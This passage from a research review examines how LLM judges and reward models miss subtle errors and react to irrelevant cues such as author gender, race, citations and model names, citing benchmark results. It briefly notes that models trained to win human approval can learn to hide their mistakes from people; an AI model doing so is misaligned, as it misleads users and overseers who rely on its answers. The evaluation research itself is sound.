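The 2026 judges seem to do slightly worse than GPT-4o, but this may be an artefact of the scoring. The test counts every unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw, but a judge that already preferred the clumsy answer is right to keep its verdict when the clear one becomes nonsense. Such cases could account for most of the flaws counted as overlooked by the 2026 judges, except Gemini 3.8 Flash. They could account for at most 14 of the 35 flaws counted as overlooked by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

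GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure is also uncertain because its results differed between runs. The model failed to switch in 8% of cases in CALM's original run, where it was called ChatGPT, and in 38% in the new run before the correction for chance. The runs used different randomness settings and possibly different versions of the model. The other five judges in the original run failed to switch in 1.5% to 6.5% of cases.

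These flaws are also blatant. The answers were rewritten using a prompt for reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible". In the pair about the pen, a book costs four dollars, a magazine half as much, and a pen one dollar less than the magazine. The rewritten answer begins "In the realm of quantum shopping", brings in unicorn horns and subtracts "the square root of a dragon's scale" before correctly concluding that the pen costs one dollar.

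A judge can reject this answer without checking any arithmetic. It may be rejecting the dragon's scale as bad style rather than bad logic, because the judges of 2026 also judge sound answers less favorably when they are rewritten in an angry or fearful tone. Another result from CALM is consistent with this. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to identify the bias in each of a set of judging prompts. For broken reasoning, the models named the right problem in only 52% and 46% of cases, although they almost always reported some problem.

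So the test mainly shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo was poor at detecting obvious nonsense and that its successors are not. It doesn't show whether they would notice one wrong step in a tidy proof. It also provides little evidence about how they judge false conclusions, since both answers in every pair reach the correct result.

### Subtle errors

Judges do much worse when a falsehood looks like the text around it. GPT-4o overlooked only 1 in 100 flaws in the broken-reasoning test. *ReFACT* (2025) tests whether models can detect scientific confabulations, which are false but plausible statements. When GPT-4o had to compare two answers in that test, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

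Models were also particularly bad at locating errors in which one technical term replaced another, such as one enzyme for a related one. A negated claim may be easier to catch because the negation shows in the sentence structure, while a swapped term leaves the sentence looking normal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have more scientific knowledge, so 60% is not an estimate of what judges can do now.

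More recent evidence links missed errors to the judge's own ability. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a small model produced two revisions of each flawed answer, one using a user's feedback and one without it. A larger model, asked to judge which was better, chose the revision based on feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have improved the answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. The lower rate is still far above chance, which suggests that a judge can often recognise a correction it would not have thought of.

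*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and writing tasks. All the judges assessed other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly. The ability to solve a question may not cause the better judgment, because some questions are easier both to answer and to judge. The paper also raises the question of whether the link between the two abilities is real.

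*No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper, found that LLM judges agreed well with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly. Its dataset includes finance questions, such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership differ. A fluent answer about consolidation can be wrong in ways that only an accountant would notice.

Two earlier benchmarks also showed that LLM judges often miss errors. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) paired correct with incorrect answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and GPT-4o was barely better than chance at picking the correct one. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) planted 22 kinds of flaws in 2,400 answers. The five LLM judges it tested missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases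 on average.

LLM judges can miss subtle errors when they score answers, just as they can when they compare them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to open-ended answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. LLM judges' scores tracked the errors less reliably than more explicit methods, such as one that splits an answer into separate statements and checks each of them. Training on scores that hardly fall as errors increase does little to teach a model to avoid them.

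Splitting the task among several judges can also help with long arguments. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), one judge checked the final answer to each problem and four others each looked for a different kind of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1, against human labels. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors reported. A single judge assessing the whole solution did clearly worse. The specialised judges still had trouble with points that required expert understanding of the mathematics.

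### How people do on the same kind of error

Experts who read carefully can catch errors that an LLM judge misses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. On average, less than 40% of the substance of their answers was correct. Another LLM graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. The models could quote legal rules but could not apply them coherently to a case, and one examiner warned that such a system could mislead a lawyer.

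Most human ratings come from people who lack time or expertise. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) compared crowd workers' error reports with expert annotations and found that the crowd workers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. A judge trained on such ratings could learn to overlook the same errors. Models trained to win human approval can also become better at hiding their mistakes from people.

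These studies don't test people and LLM judges on the same planted errors, so they can't show which is generally better at finding them. They do show that "human-level" can mean very different things, since an LLM judge might match a hurried crowd worker and still fall far short of an examiner.

### Error or bias?

Zhou and colleagues classify both fallacy oversight and mistakes about familiar knowledge as errors rather than biases. In their example of the second, a user asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct answer explains that the person didn't break the ice, while the wrong one claims that the person overcame the shyness and started a conversation. A judge that prefers the wrong answer has misunderstood the idiom, which can happen without the influence of any irrelevant cue.

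Much of the evidence supports the view that judges miss errors because they lack knowledge. They miss more errors on questions they can't solve, and the expensive judge praised a kind of bug that it also produced itself. Calling these failures bias could lead a developer to remove cues from the prompt when the judge needs more knowledge.

An LLM judge's errors can lean in one direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well chatbots remember what users have told them, used two LLM judges on 1,543 questions, and researchers classified the judges' mistakes by hand. Of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes that affected whether an answer counted as right or wrong, 76.6% were too generous, and it marked 21 wrong answers as correct. The other judge, POLLUX, was too strict in 63.8% of such mistakes and often treated correct answers as incomplete. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore change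 the scores in a predictable direction.

Li and colleagues write that when a GPT model judges medical text by another GPT model, both may miss the same errors, so the text gets a higher score than it deserves. This gives an unfair advantage to models that resemble the judge.

But a pattern is not enough to make an error a bias in Zhou and colleagues' sense. A judge can be lenient towards every answer, or ignorant of one whole subject, without reacting to any irrelevant feature. The objection becomes stronger if wording affects whether the judge notices a falsehood. Let m(Z) be the share of falsehoods a judge misses when the answers have style Z. If missing them is purely a matter of knowledge, style should make no difference:

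m(confident) = m(plain)

Suppose a judge misses 20 of 100 false answers when they are worded plainly and 35 when the same answers are worded confidently. The answers are equally false in both versions, so the 15 extra misses are a bias by Zhou and colleagues' definition. The other 20 misses may still be errors.

JudgeBiasBench comes close to testing whether confident wording makes judges worse at spotting falsehoods. Its example of such wording is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". However, the worse answer in a pair need not contain a falsehood, and the test changes the confidence of both answers. A proper test would use four versions of each answer, true and false, each in plain and in confident wording. The true versions are needed because a judge might reward confidence in every answer without becoming worse at spotting falsehoods.

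The study by Hosking and colleagues suggests that confidence hides errors from people. The same is plausible for LLM judges, since a judge that can't check a claim has little to go on except how it sounds, but the evidence is less direct. Zhou and colleagues are right to separate error from bias, but one wrong verdict can involve both.

### What a source or a reference answer changes

A judge cannot detect some errors from the reply alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge given only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

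Better judges don't solve this problem. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims, each with a source document that either supported it or did not. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document easily beat the most expensive judge without it, although the latter cost at least ten times as much.

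A reference answer shows the judge one correct solution rather than the evidence. Its effect depends on how many correct answers exist, as two experiments with the same judge show:

| The judge also sees | Factual questions with one correct answer | Sentences in news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |
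| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the factual questions, the judges did better with the reference than with the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. The difference was smaller on the wrong answers alone, where they detected 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

For the summaries, adding a reference summary raised the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged from 31%, when it had only the article, to 70%. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. The result comes from one dataset and one judge, but repeated runs confirmed it.

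*No Free Labels* found that a weaker judge with a good human-written reference answer could agree with experts more closely than a stronger judge with a model-written reference answer. A wrong reference can mislead a judge that would have been right without it.

### Search and other checking tools

A search tool could supply a source when none is available, and *LLMs-as-Judges* recommends retrieval for questions where a model's knowledge may be out of date. Kumar and colleagues gave judges documents rather than letting them search, but their results suggest that finding the right document matters more than excluding irrelevant ones. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right one reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. When a wrong document replaced the right one, the judge made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no document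 and 7.5 with the right one.

When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the right document, it found 98% as many errors as with the whole text, but it made slightly more false accusations. Asking it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely changed the number of errors it found.

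The checking tool doesn't have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a small entailment model, which only decides whether one text follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on retrieved passages, while the LLM judge found 91.5%. The entailment model also produced a quarter fewer false positives. On news summaries, which rephrase their sources more freely, it was hardly better than guessing.

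A judge that lacks the right information can make answers worse if a system acts on its criticism. In one experiment, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions those answers had to follow, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no feedback, the share rose to 87%.

### Worked solutions

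A judge can also write its own reference by solving the problem before it judges. This mainly helps when the judge would otherwise fail to check the answer. *S2J* rewarded judges in training for solving the problem as well as for judging correctly, and average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. Merely asking for a solution in the prompt had mixed results in *CALM*, improving GLM-4's accuracy by about 7% and GPT-4-Turbo's by only 0.7%.

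If the judge can't solve the problem, its solution is a bad reference. In the commit-first experiments, judges committed to their own solution before assessing the answer. This helped on the interval task but backfired on a task about durations, which neither judge solved in any of three attempts. The experiments covered only two judges and four tasks, but they support testing a judge on a few problems with known answers before relying on its solutions to the rest.

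## Gender and other identity cues

An LLM judge can show gender bias in two ways. It may fail to penalize sexist or stereotyped content, or its verdict may change with the stated gender of the answer's author. In the bread example, suppose answer A, the correct one, adds that keeping bread fresh is a wife's job. A judge that rates A as highly as before shows the first kind of bias. Now suppose that A contains no such remark, but a note at the end of the prompt identifies its author as a woman. A judge that switches to B because of this note shows the second kind.

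In Zhou and colleagues' terms, only the reaction to the note is a judgment bias, because the author's gender has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. The remark about wives makes the answer worse, so overlooking it is closer to a judgment error, like overlooking a false statement. Hiding the author's gender from the judge prevents the bias but doesn't stop the judge from overlooking the sexist remark.

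### Sexist and stereotyped answers

Neither CALM nor JudgeBiasBench tests whether judges penalise sexist content, so the evidence is indirect. One reason to expect that judges sometimes fail to do so is that none of the six criteria in CALM's judging prompt, which include helpfulness and accuracy, covers stereotypes. A judge could detect the remark about wives without counting it in the verdict.

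Language models have also picked up stereotypes from their training text. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), who found that models' judgments about occupations often followed gender stereotypes. A judge that associates nursing with women may not penalize an answer that assumes a nurse is a woman.

Models may also apply different standards to men and women. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) cites research in which models favoured female characters in otherwise equivalent moral scenarios. A judge with this tendency might penalise a joke about women drivers but accept the same joke about men.

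Some researchers use LLM judges to look for gendered language. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess, in 19 categories, persuasive texts written by language models. When Qwen2.5-72B assessed them instead, its findings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments, where 1 would mean the same ranking of the categories. The two models largely agreed, but they may share blind spots, so people might not find the same patterns.

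A direct test would add a stereotyped remark to some answers and a harmless remark of the same length to others, then ask LLM judges and people to rate the answers. The human ratings would matter more than in a test of arithmetic, because people disagree about what is sexist and there is no answer key.

### Answers with a stated author

JudgeBiasBench reports the highest figures for judges' reactions to an author's gender. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

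| Judges | Gender sentence | Race sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 LLM judges | 8.9% to 27.8% (median 18.1%) | 12.7% to 40.4% (median 23.8%) |
| 4 reward models (Skywork and GRM) | 15.2% to 23.2% | 18.0% to 24.0% |
| 3 reward models (RM-RB2 series) | 32.5% to 35.2% | 39.3% to 55.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are particularly vulnerable to gender and race bias, but most of the difference between reward models and LLM judges comes from the three RM-RB2 models. The other four reward models score within the range of the LLM judges. The RM-RB2 models all use Llama 3.1 8B as their base model, but so does the Skywork model with the lowest gender bias rate of any reward model, 15.2%. The base model is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the training data is a more likely explanation.

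*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines reward models with different architectures, trained on several public preference datasets. Putting short demographic phrases in front of the answers revealed gender and racial bias in models of every architecture, which suggests that they learned the bias from the preference data.

Lukassen and colleagues obtained far lower figures. They added a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" at the end of the prompt, naming one of six groups: women, Black people, homosexual people, people with HIV, refugees or Muslims. In the five LLM judges from 2026, these identity notes changed between 0 and 2 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while a neutral note about a software engineer changed between −1 and 2. The two judges from 2024 changed more verdicts, but the type of note again made little difference. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, both types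 changed 4 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. In GPT-4o, identity notes changed 3 and the neutral note changed 4.

In the original CALM tests, notes about women and refugees affected judges most. In the new run, the effect no longer differed among the six groups. Only Kev 4B, a small typed decision model, met the paper's rule for bias. Identity notes changed 9 of every 100 of its verdicts, compared with 5 for the neutral note.

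In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer's author as male and the other's as female, then swapped the labels. Across six judges, on both factual explanations and stories, the swap shifted verdicts by at most 6 percentage points towards the woman and at most 4 towards the man. Labelling the authors as Black or white also had small effects, although Llama 3 70B favoured the Black author by 8 points on stories.

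When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one author as old and the other as young, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the old author by 21 points on explanations and 29 on stories. The small gender effects are more informative because the same method found this large effect of age.

However, this measure captures only the net preference. If swapping the labels changes 20 of 100 verdicts, 10 in favour of the man and 10 in favour of the woman, the net shift is zero even though the labels affected a fifth of the verdicts. With only 100 pairs per test, a net shift of a few points could also be due to the choice of pairs.

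### Possible reasons for the gap

JudgeBiasBench's figures include verdicts that would have changed by chance, while Lukassen and colleagues' figures do not. This difference explains part of the gap for LLM judges, but not the high rates for reward models. A reward model gives the same answer practically the same score each time because it writes no text and so picks no words at random.

The two studies also tested mostly different judges, but both included GPT-3.5 Turbo. In JudgeBiasBench, the gender sentence made 16.3% of its correct verdicts wrong. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, identity notes changed about 8% of its verdicts before the correction for chance and 4% after it. The JudgeBiasBench rate is therefore about twice as high when neither figure is corrected for chance. This comparison is rough because the answer pairs differ and the model's version may differ too.

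The position of the cue probably explains much of what remains. A note at the end of the prompt doesn't change either answer, whereas "I am a woman" becomes part of the answer. This is an odd way to open an explanation of decimals, and if an AI assistant wrote it, the statement is also false. A judge could reasonably mark the answer down for it, but JudgeBiasBench counts this as bias. The benchmark has no control that puts a sentence like "I am a software engineer" in the same place, which would show how much of the effect comes from the oddness alone.

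Oddness can't easily explain every result. The gender and race sentences are equally out of place, but the gender sentence spoiled 33.5% of the correct verdicts of the reward model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2, while the race sentence spoiled 55.0%. The two tests use different answer pairs, but with about 250 correct verdicts in each, a gap of more than 20 points is far too large to be due to chance. Two other reward models reacted slightly less to the race sentence than to the gender sentence, so the race test's verdicts are not much easier to upset in general. The Llama model has probably learned to penalise the mention of being Black.

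JudgeBiasBench may also miss some bias because of how Zhou and colleagues selected the pairs. Their check with Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs. Only an identity sentence had been added to these answers, so a damaging rewrite can't explain the removals. Gemini's choice either differed from the original human preference or changed because of the identity sentence. Two human annotators checked a sample from only the seven style tests, so they didn't assess whether the identity sentences made the answers worse.

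The evidence suggests that a label naming an author's gender hardly affects the LLM judges of 2026. Some reward models react to identity, and this matters more in training because their scores shape what another model learns to write.

### Speakers' job titles in fact-checking

A judge that checks facts often sees who made a claim, so gender can enter the prompt more naturally. Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested this with 8,243 short statements from LIAR, a dataset of claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They gave each speaker a neutral, a male and a female job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman", and asked six models whether the statement was true or false. The models were GPT-4.1 Mini and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

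In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini labeled the false statement "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" as false when the speaker was a "U.S. Representative" or a "Male U.S. Representative", but as true when the speaker was a "Female U.S. Representative". It labeled another false statement, that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves, as true only when the speaker was a "Male Judge".

Replacing a male title with a female one changed between 6.5% and 23.6% of verdicts, depending on the model. Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to gender, but some may be due to chance, because they used the models' default settings, which usually allow some randomness. They ran every prompt five times, so they could have measured how often a verdict changed when the title stayed the same, but they don't report this.

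Chance seems to have played a large part in the changes, because both models changed their verdicts at nearly the same rate whichever two titles were compared. The rate was between 23.1% and 23.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, the least stable model, and between 14.2% and 14.6% for Phi-4 14B. If gender were the main cause, one would expect the rate to differ more between the three pairs of titles.

GPT-4.1 Mini shows a different pattern. With three titles and only two possible verdicts, at most one title can disagree with the other two. Let uₙ, uₘ and u_f be the shares of statements on which only the neutral, male or female title gets a different verdict. The share of verdicts that differ between two titles is then the sum of their two values:

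F(male, female) = uₘ + u_f = 3.0% + 3.5% = 6.5%

F(neutral, male) = uₙ + uₘ = 7.4% + 3.0% = 10.4%

F(neutral, female) = uₙ + u_f = 7.4% + 3.5% = 10.9%

The neutral title was the odd one out more than twice as often as either of the others. If all changes were random, the three shares would be about equal. Whether a title mentioned gender therefore affected the model much more than which gender it mentioned.

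Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model more consistent when gender terms are explicit. A simpler explanation is that the model may be responding to the wording, since "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" are both unusual titles. The software engineer note in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues addresses the same problem.

Five of the six models had a small but consistent preference for one gender. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B called statements false 2.3 percentage points more often when the speaker had a male title rather than a female one, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 2.2 points more often. Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B called statements false more often when the title was female, by 0.8 and 0.7 points. GPT-4.1 Mini had no significant preference.

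The difference between instability and preference is clearest in Llama 3.2 3B. Of every 100 statements, it labelled about 13 false only when the speaker had the male title and about 11 false only when the speaker had the female title. Most of these changes cancel out in the totals, but each one still affects a speaker. The remaining preference is a gap of 2.3 points, which means men would receive about 230 more "false" labels than women for the same 10,000 statements.

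People can also treat the same kind of content differently depending on gender. IZA's *Gender bias on social media* (2024) describes research by Khan, Rand and Shurchkov in which male users flagged women's posts more often on male-dominated topics. The larger gaps in the fact-checking models disadvantaged men, but flagging a post is a different task from checking a political claim. A fair comparison would have people judge the same statements, with the same job titles, as the models did.

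The human result also shows why an average across topics can mislead. A model might rate women's claims as less credible on engineering and men's as less credible on childcare, yet show almost no gender gap overall. Chalehchaleh and colleagues leave differences between topics to future work. They also excluded statements whose wording revealed the speaker's gender, which avoided a confound but left out some of the ways gender appears in real claims.

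### Names, pronouns and dialect

Lukassen and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that judges treat these groups fairly. A model may have learned in training to ignore explicit labels and still respond to the associations of a name. The six identities also include "female" but not "male", so the test doesn't directly compare men with women.

Studies have found that names affect language models' decisions, although most concern decisions about people rather than comparisons of answers. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* cites two from 2024. Levy and colleagues found that models' decisions differed between male, female and gender-neutral names. An and colleagues found that hiring decisions varied with the gender, race and ethnicity associated with a name, and that the prompt's wording affected the size of the differences.

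*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports smaller effects from tests of 11 models on short case descriptions. Changing a person's demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions on average, less than half the rate for changes in authority. The average doesn't show whether the reversals mostly harm one group or cancel out.

Gender could also affect a model's advice on family law. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case, once with gendered names and once with neutral labels, and asked how the parents should share the care of their child. Some of the models' proposals followed gender-dependent patterns. The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory, so it doesn't establish that the names caused the differences.

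Names are more realistic than labels but harder to interpret, because they can also suggest a person's age, ethnicity or social class. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), which tests AI-assisted peer review, uses only English-sounding names and pairs men's and women's names with the same universities, so that differences in ethnicity or academic prestige don't look like gender effects. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* separates the effects of names and pronouns by running two tests. The first changes both, and the second uses a gender-neutral name and changes only the pronouns.

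Gendered words inside a text may matter less than names. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral terms barely changed GPT-4o's findings. The correlation between the original and neutral versions was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments. But these correlations compare only the order of the 19 categories, so they would miss a shift that affected them all equally.

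Zhou and colleagues cite *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025), which reports biases against African American Language in reward models. A preference for standard English may be justified in a formal letter, but not in an explanation of how to store bread. Deleting names and pronouns wouldn't prevent this bias, because dialect is part of the answer's wording and is harder to remove.

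## Citations, experts and other signs of authority

A sign of authority is either a reference inside the answer, such as a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person, or a label in the judge's prompt that gives the answer's source, such as "written by an expert" or "AI-generated". In the bread example, the made-up baking handbook that answer B cites is a reference. A note above answer B crediting it to a professional baker would be a label.

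A label mentioning the baker leaves the answer unchanged, so a judge that favours answer B because of it is reacting to something outside the text. A reference to the handbook is part of the answer and adds the claim that the handbook exists and supports the advice. If the handbook doesn't exist, answer B contains a second falsehood.

### Invented books, addresses and quotations

To create citations for CALM, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo an answer and a template to fill in. The book template had fields for a random surname and initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title related to the topic and a page number. For quotations, GPT-4-Turbo chose a very famous politician or scientist who could plausibly have commented on the topic. The citation then went in parentheses at the end of the answer.

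Lukassen and colleagues replaced CALM's mixed-up citations with new ones, using the same model and nearly the same prompts. In each of 150 pairs of answers, they attached a book citation, a web address and a quotation in turn, first to the worse answer and then to the better one. For example, an answer stating that the last step in a young bird's development is leaving the nest has a book citation to page 142 of *The Journey of Avian Life* by J. Barnett.

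The first two columns of figures give the excess, which is how many more verdicts per 100 changed than chance would explain. The other three show how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | Excess, worse answer cited | Excess, better answer cited | Correct, no citation | Correct, worse answer cited | Correct, better answer cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 7 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
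| GPT-4o | 12 | 14 | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 29 | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 31 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 35 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 29 | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 26 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

All five LLM judges from 2026 were biased against the cited answer. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better one had it. The typed decision models had a weaker bias in the same direction, and their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% in the first case and fell to 41% in the second.

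Citations predicted the 2026 LLM judges' verdicts better than answer quality did. Across cases where the citation was on the better answer and cases where it was on the worse one, the judges chose the answer without a citation 76% to 84% of the time, but the better answer only about 60% of the time. Their higher accuracy when the worse answer had the citation therefore doesn't indicate better judgment.

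Adding a citation to an answer roughly halved how often Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it, from 74 to 35 of 100 cases for the better answer and from 26 to 13 for the worse one. The excess was about four times as large for the better answer (35 compared with 9), mostly because the judge chose that answer more often without citations and so had more verdicts to change.

The kind of citation made some difference when it was added to the better answer. The median LLM judge of 2026 kept 69% of its verdicts when the citation was a web address, 60% when it was a book and 59% when it was a quotation. Ye and colleagues had also found that web addresses affected judges least, which they attributed to the addresses being short and familiar to the models.

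### Has the bias reversed?

Ye and colleagues describe a judge that openly preferred answers with fake citations. In the new tests, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still does this. A citation raised the share of its verdicts favoring an answer by 12 percentage points when the answer was the worse one and by 6 when it was the better one. With the 2026 LLM judges, a citation lowered the share by 14 to 36 points for the worse answer and by 32 to 39 for the better one.

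GPT-4o's results complicate the idea that judges began responding differently to citations after 2024. The model was one of CALM's original judges, yet in the new run it chose an answer 13 or 14 percentage points less often when citations were added. CALM's figures could not have revealed this, because a robustness rate counts changes toward and away from the cited answer alike.

CALM's robustness rates for citations ranged from 0.662 for ChatGPT to 0.865 for Claude 3.5. Subtracting them from the consistency rates shows roughly how many more verdicts changed when a citation was added than when the question was simply repeated: 24 per 100 for ChatGPT, 14 for GPT-4o and only 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o's figure is close to its 12 and 14 in the new run, where its verdicts moved away from the citation. They may have done so in 2024 too.

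The mixed-up citations are another reason for doubt. If Ye and colleagues ran their tests on the citations they later released, many judges saw an answer with a reference on an unrelated subject and could reasonably have rejected it. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer models is clear, but CALM doesn't establish that the stronger judges of 2024 trusted citations.

### Judges that still reward citations

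Some small judges still favour answers that appeal to authority. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of answers in which only the worse one makes such an appeal. In their example, the worse answer cites volume 4 of a made-up *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* for the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

After the change, Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, got 62.5% of the cases it had previously judged correctly wrong. Chance alone can't explain this, since a judge that chose at random would get only half of them wrong. For two other specialised judges, Auto-J and JudgeLM, the figures were 42.4% and 28.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that current methods of training models to judge may encourage them to rely on superficial features.

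The rates were much lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.1%), o4-mini (5.6%) and the seven reward models (3.5% to 12.4%). A citation on the worse answer seldom misled these judges, but a judge biased against citations would do equally well by this measure.

### Bias or good sense?

Penalizing an answer for an invented citation is a bias only if the citation doesn't make the answer worse. A reference to a book that doesn't exist is false, and it can mislead readers who trust it and waste the time of those who look for it, so a lower verdict may be correct.

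Many of the test citations also look suspicious. The one for *The Journey of Avian Life* includes "topic:" followed by a few keywords, which GPT-4-Turbo copied from the template. A real reference wouldn't contain them. Citing a source for something as obvious as a bird leaving its nest is also odd. The pairs come from a collection that includes computer code and role play, where even a reference to a real book would often be out of place.

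The judges' verdicts tended to change on the same prompts. When adding a citation to the better answer changed one 2026 LLM judge's verdict, it changed another's in 60% of cases, compared with 23% when the first judge kept its verdict. Some citations may have been so implausible that most judges rated the answer lower. Some pairs of answers may also have been so close in quality that almost any flaw would have reversed the verdict.

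Good sense is a less convincing explanation for the size of the effect. After a citation was added to the better answer, the median LLM judge of 2026 chose the worse one in 69% of cases, about twice as often as before. One bad reference may well justify rejecting medical advice, where it can make a dangerous claim seem credible, but it is harder to see why it should outweigh everything else in an answer about a bird.

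The judges also could not look up sources, so they could assess only how plausible a source seemed. They might reject a real but obscure book for the same reason as an invented one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore conclude that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to reject them.

Such a test would compare two changes in the share of verdicts for an answer, Δ(real) after adding a genuine, relevant source and Δ(invented) after adding a fake one. There are three main possibilities:

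- Δ(invented) < 0 ≤ Δ(real): the judge distinguishes fake sources from real ones.
- Δ(invented) ≈ Δ(real) < 0: the judge distrusts citations in general.
- Δ(invented) ≈ Δ(real) > 0: the judge defers to citations in general.

Δ(invented) for the 2026 LLM judges ranges from −14 to −39 points, which rules out the third possibility but not the second. The test should include obscure works, because a judge without a search tool may recognise only famous ones. It should also include real books that don't support the claims they are cited for, since a genuine reference can still be misleading.

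In training, a model rewarded by a judge that penalizes only fake sources would learn not to invent them. If the judge penalized all sources, the model would learn to leave them out, making its claims harder to check.

### Famous model names

A model's name can also signal authority. One of CALM's tests replaces the neutral labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of two language models. Lukassen and colleagues labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer with the name of an old or weak one, such as Llama-2-7B.

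This changed 10 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the names affected its verdicts without making it favor the famous model. Among the LLM judges of 2026, four changed only 1 or 2 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 6 (confidence interval 3 to 10), and its share of verdicts for the answer with the famous name rose by 10 percentage points, so it may have a moderate bias.

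The excess varied far more among the typed decision models, from 2 to 21. Three of the eight met the paper's condition for a bias, and two of those three have only 4 billion parameters.

### Human and AI labels

People who can't check a health answer may rely on its stated source. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges do the same. It uses 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and another by GPT-4o, similar in length and format. Each answer is labelled "Human Authored" in one version and "AI-Generated" in another.

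Forty people without a medical background each read 12 answers and rated their trust in them on a five-point scale, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. No one saw the same answer with both labels. Their average ratings were:

| Real author | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

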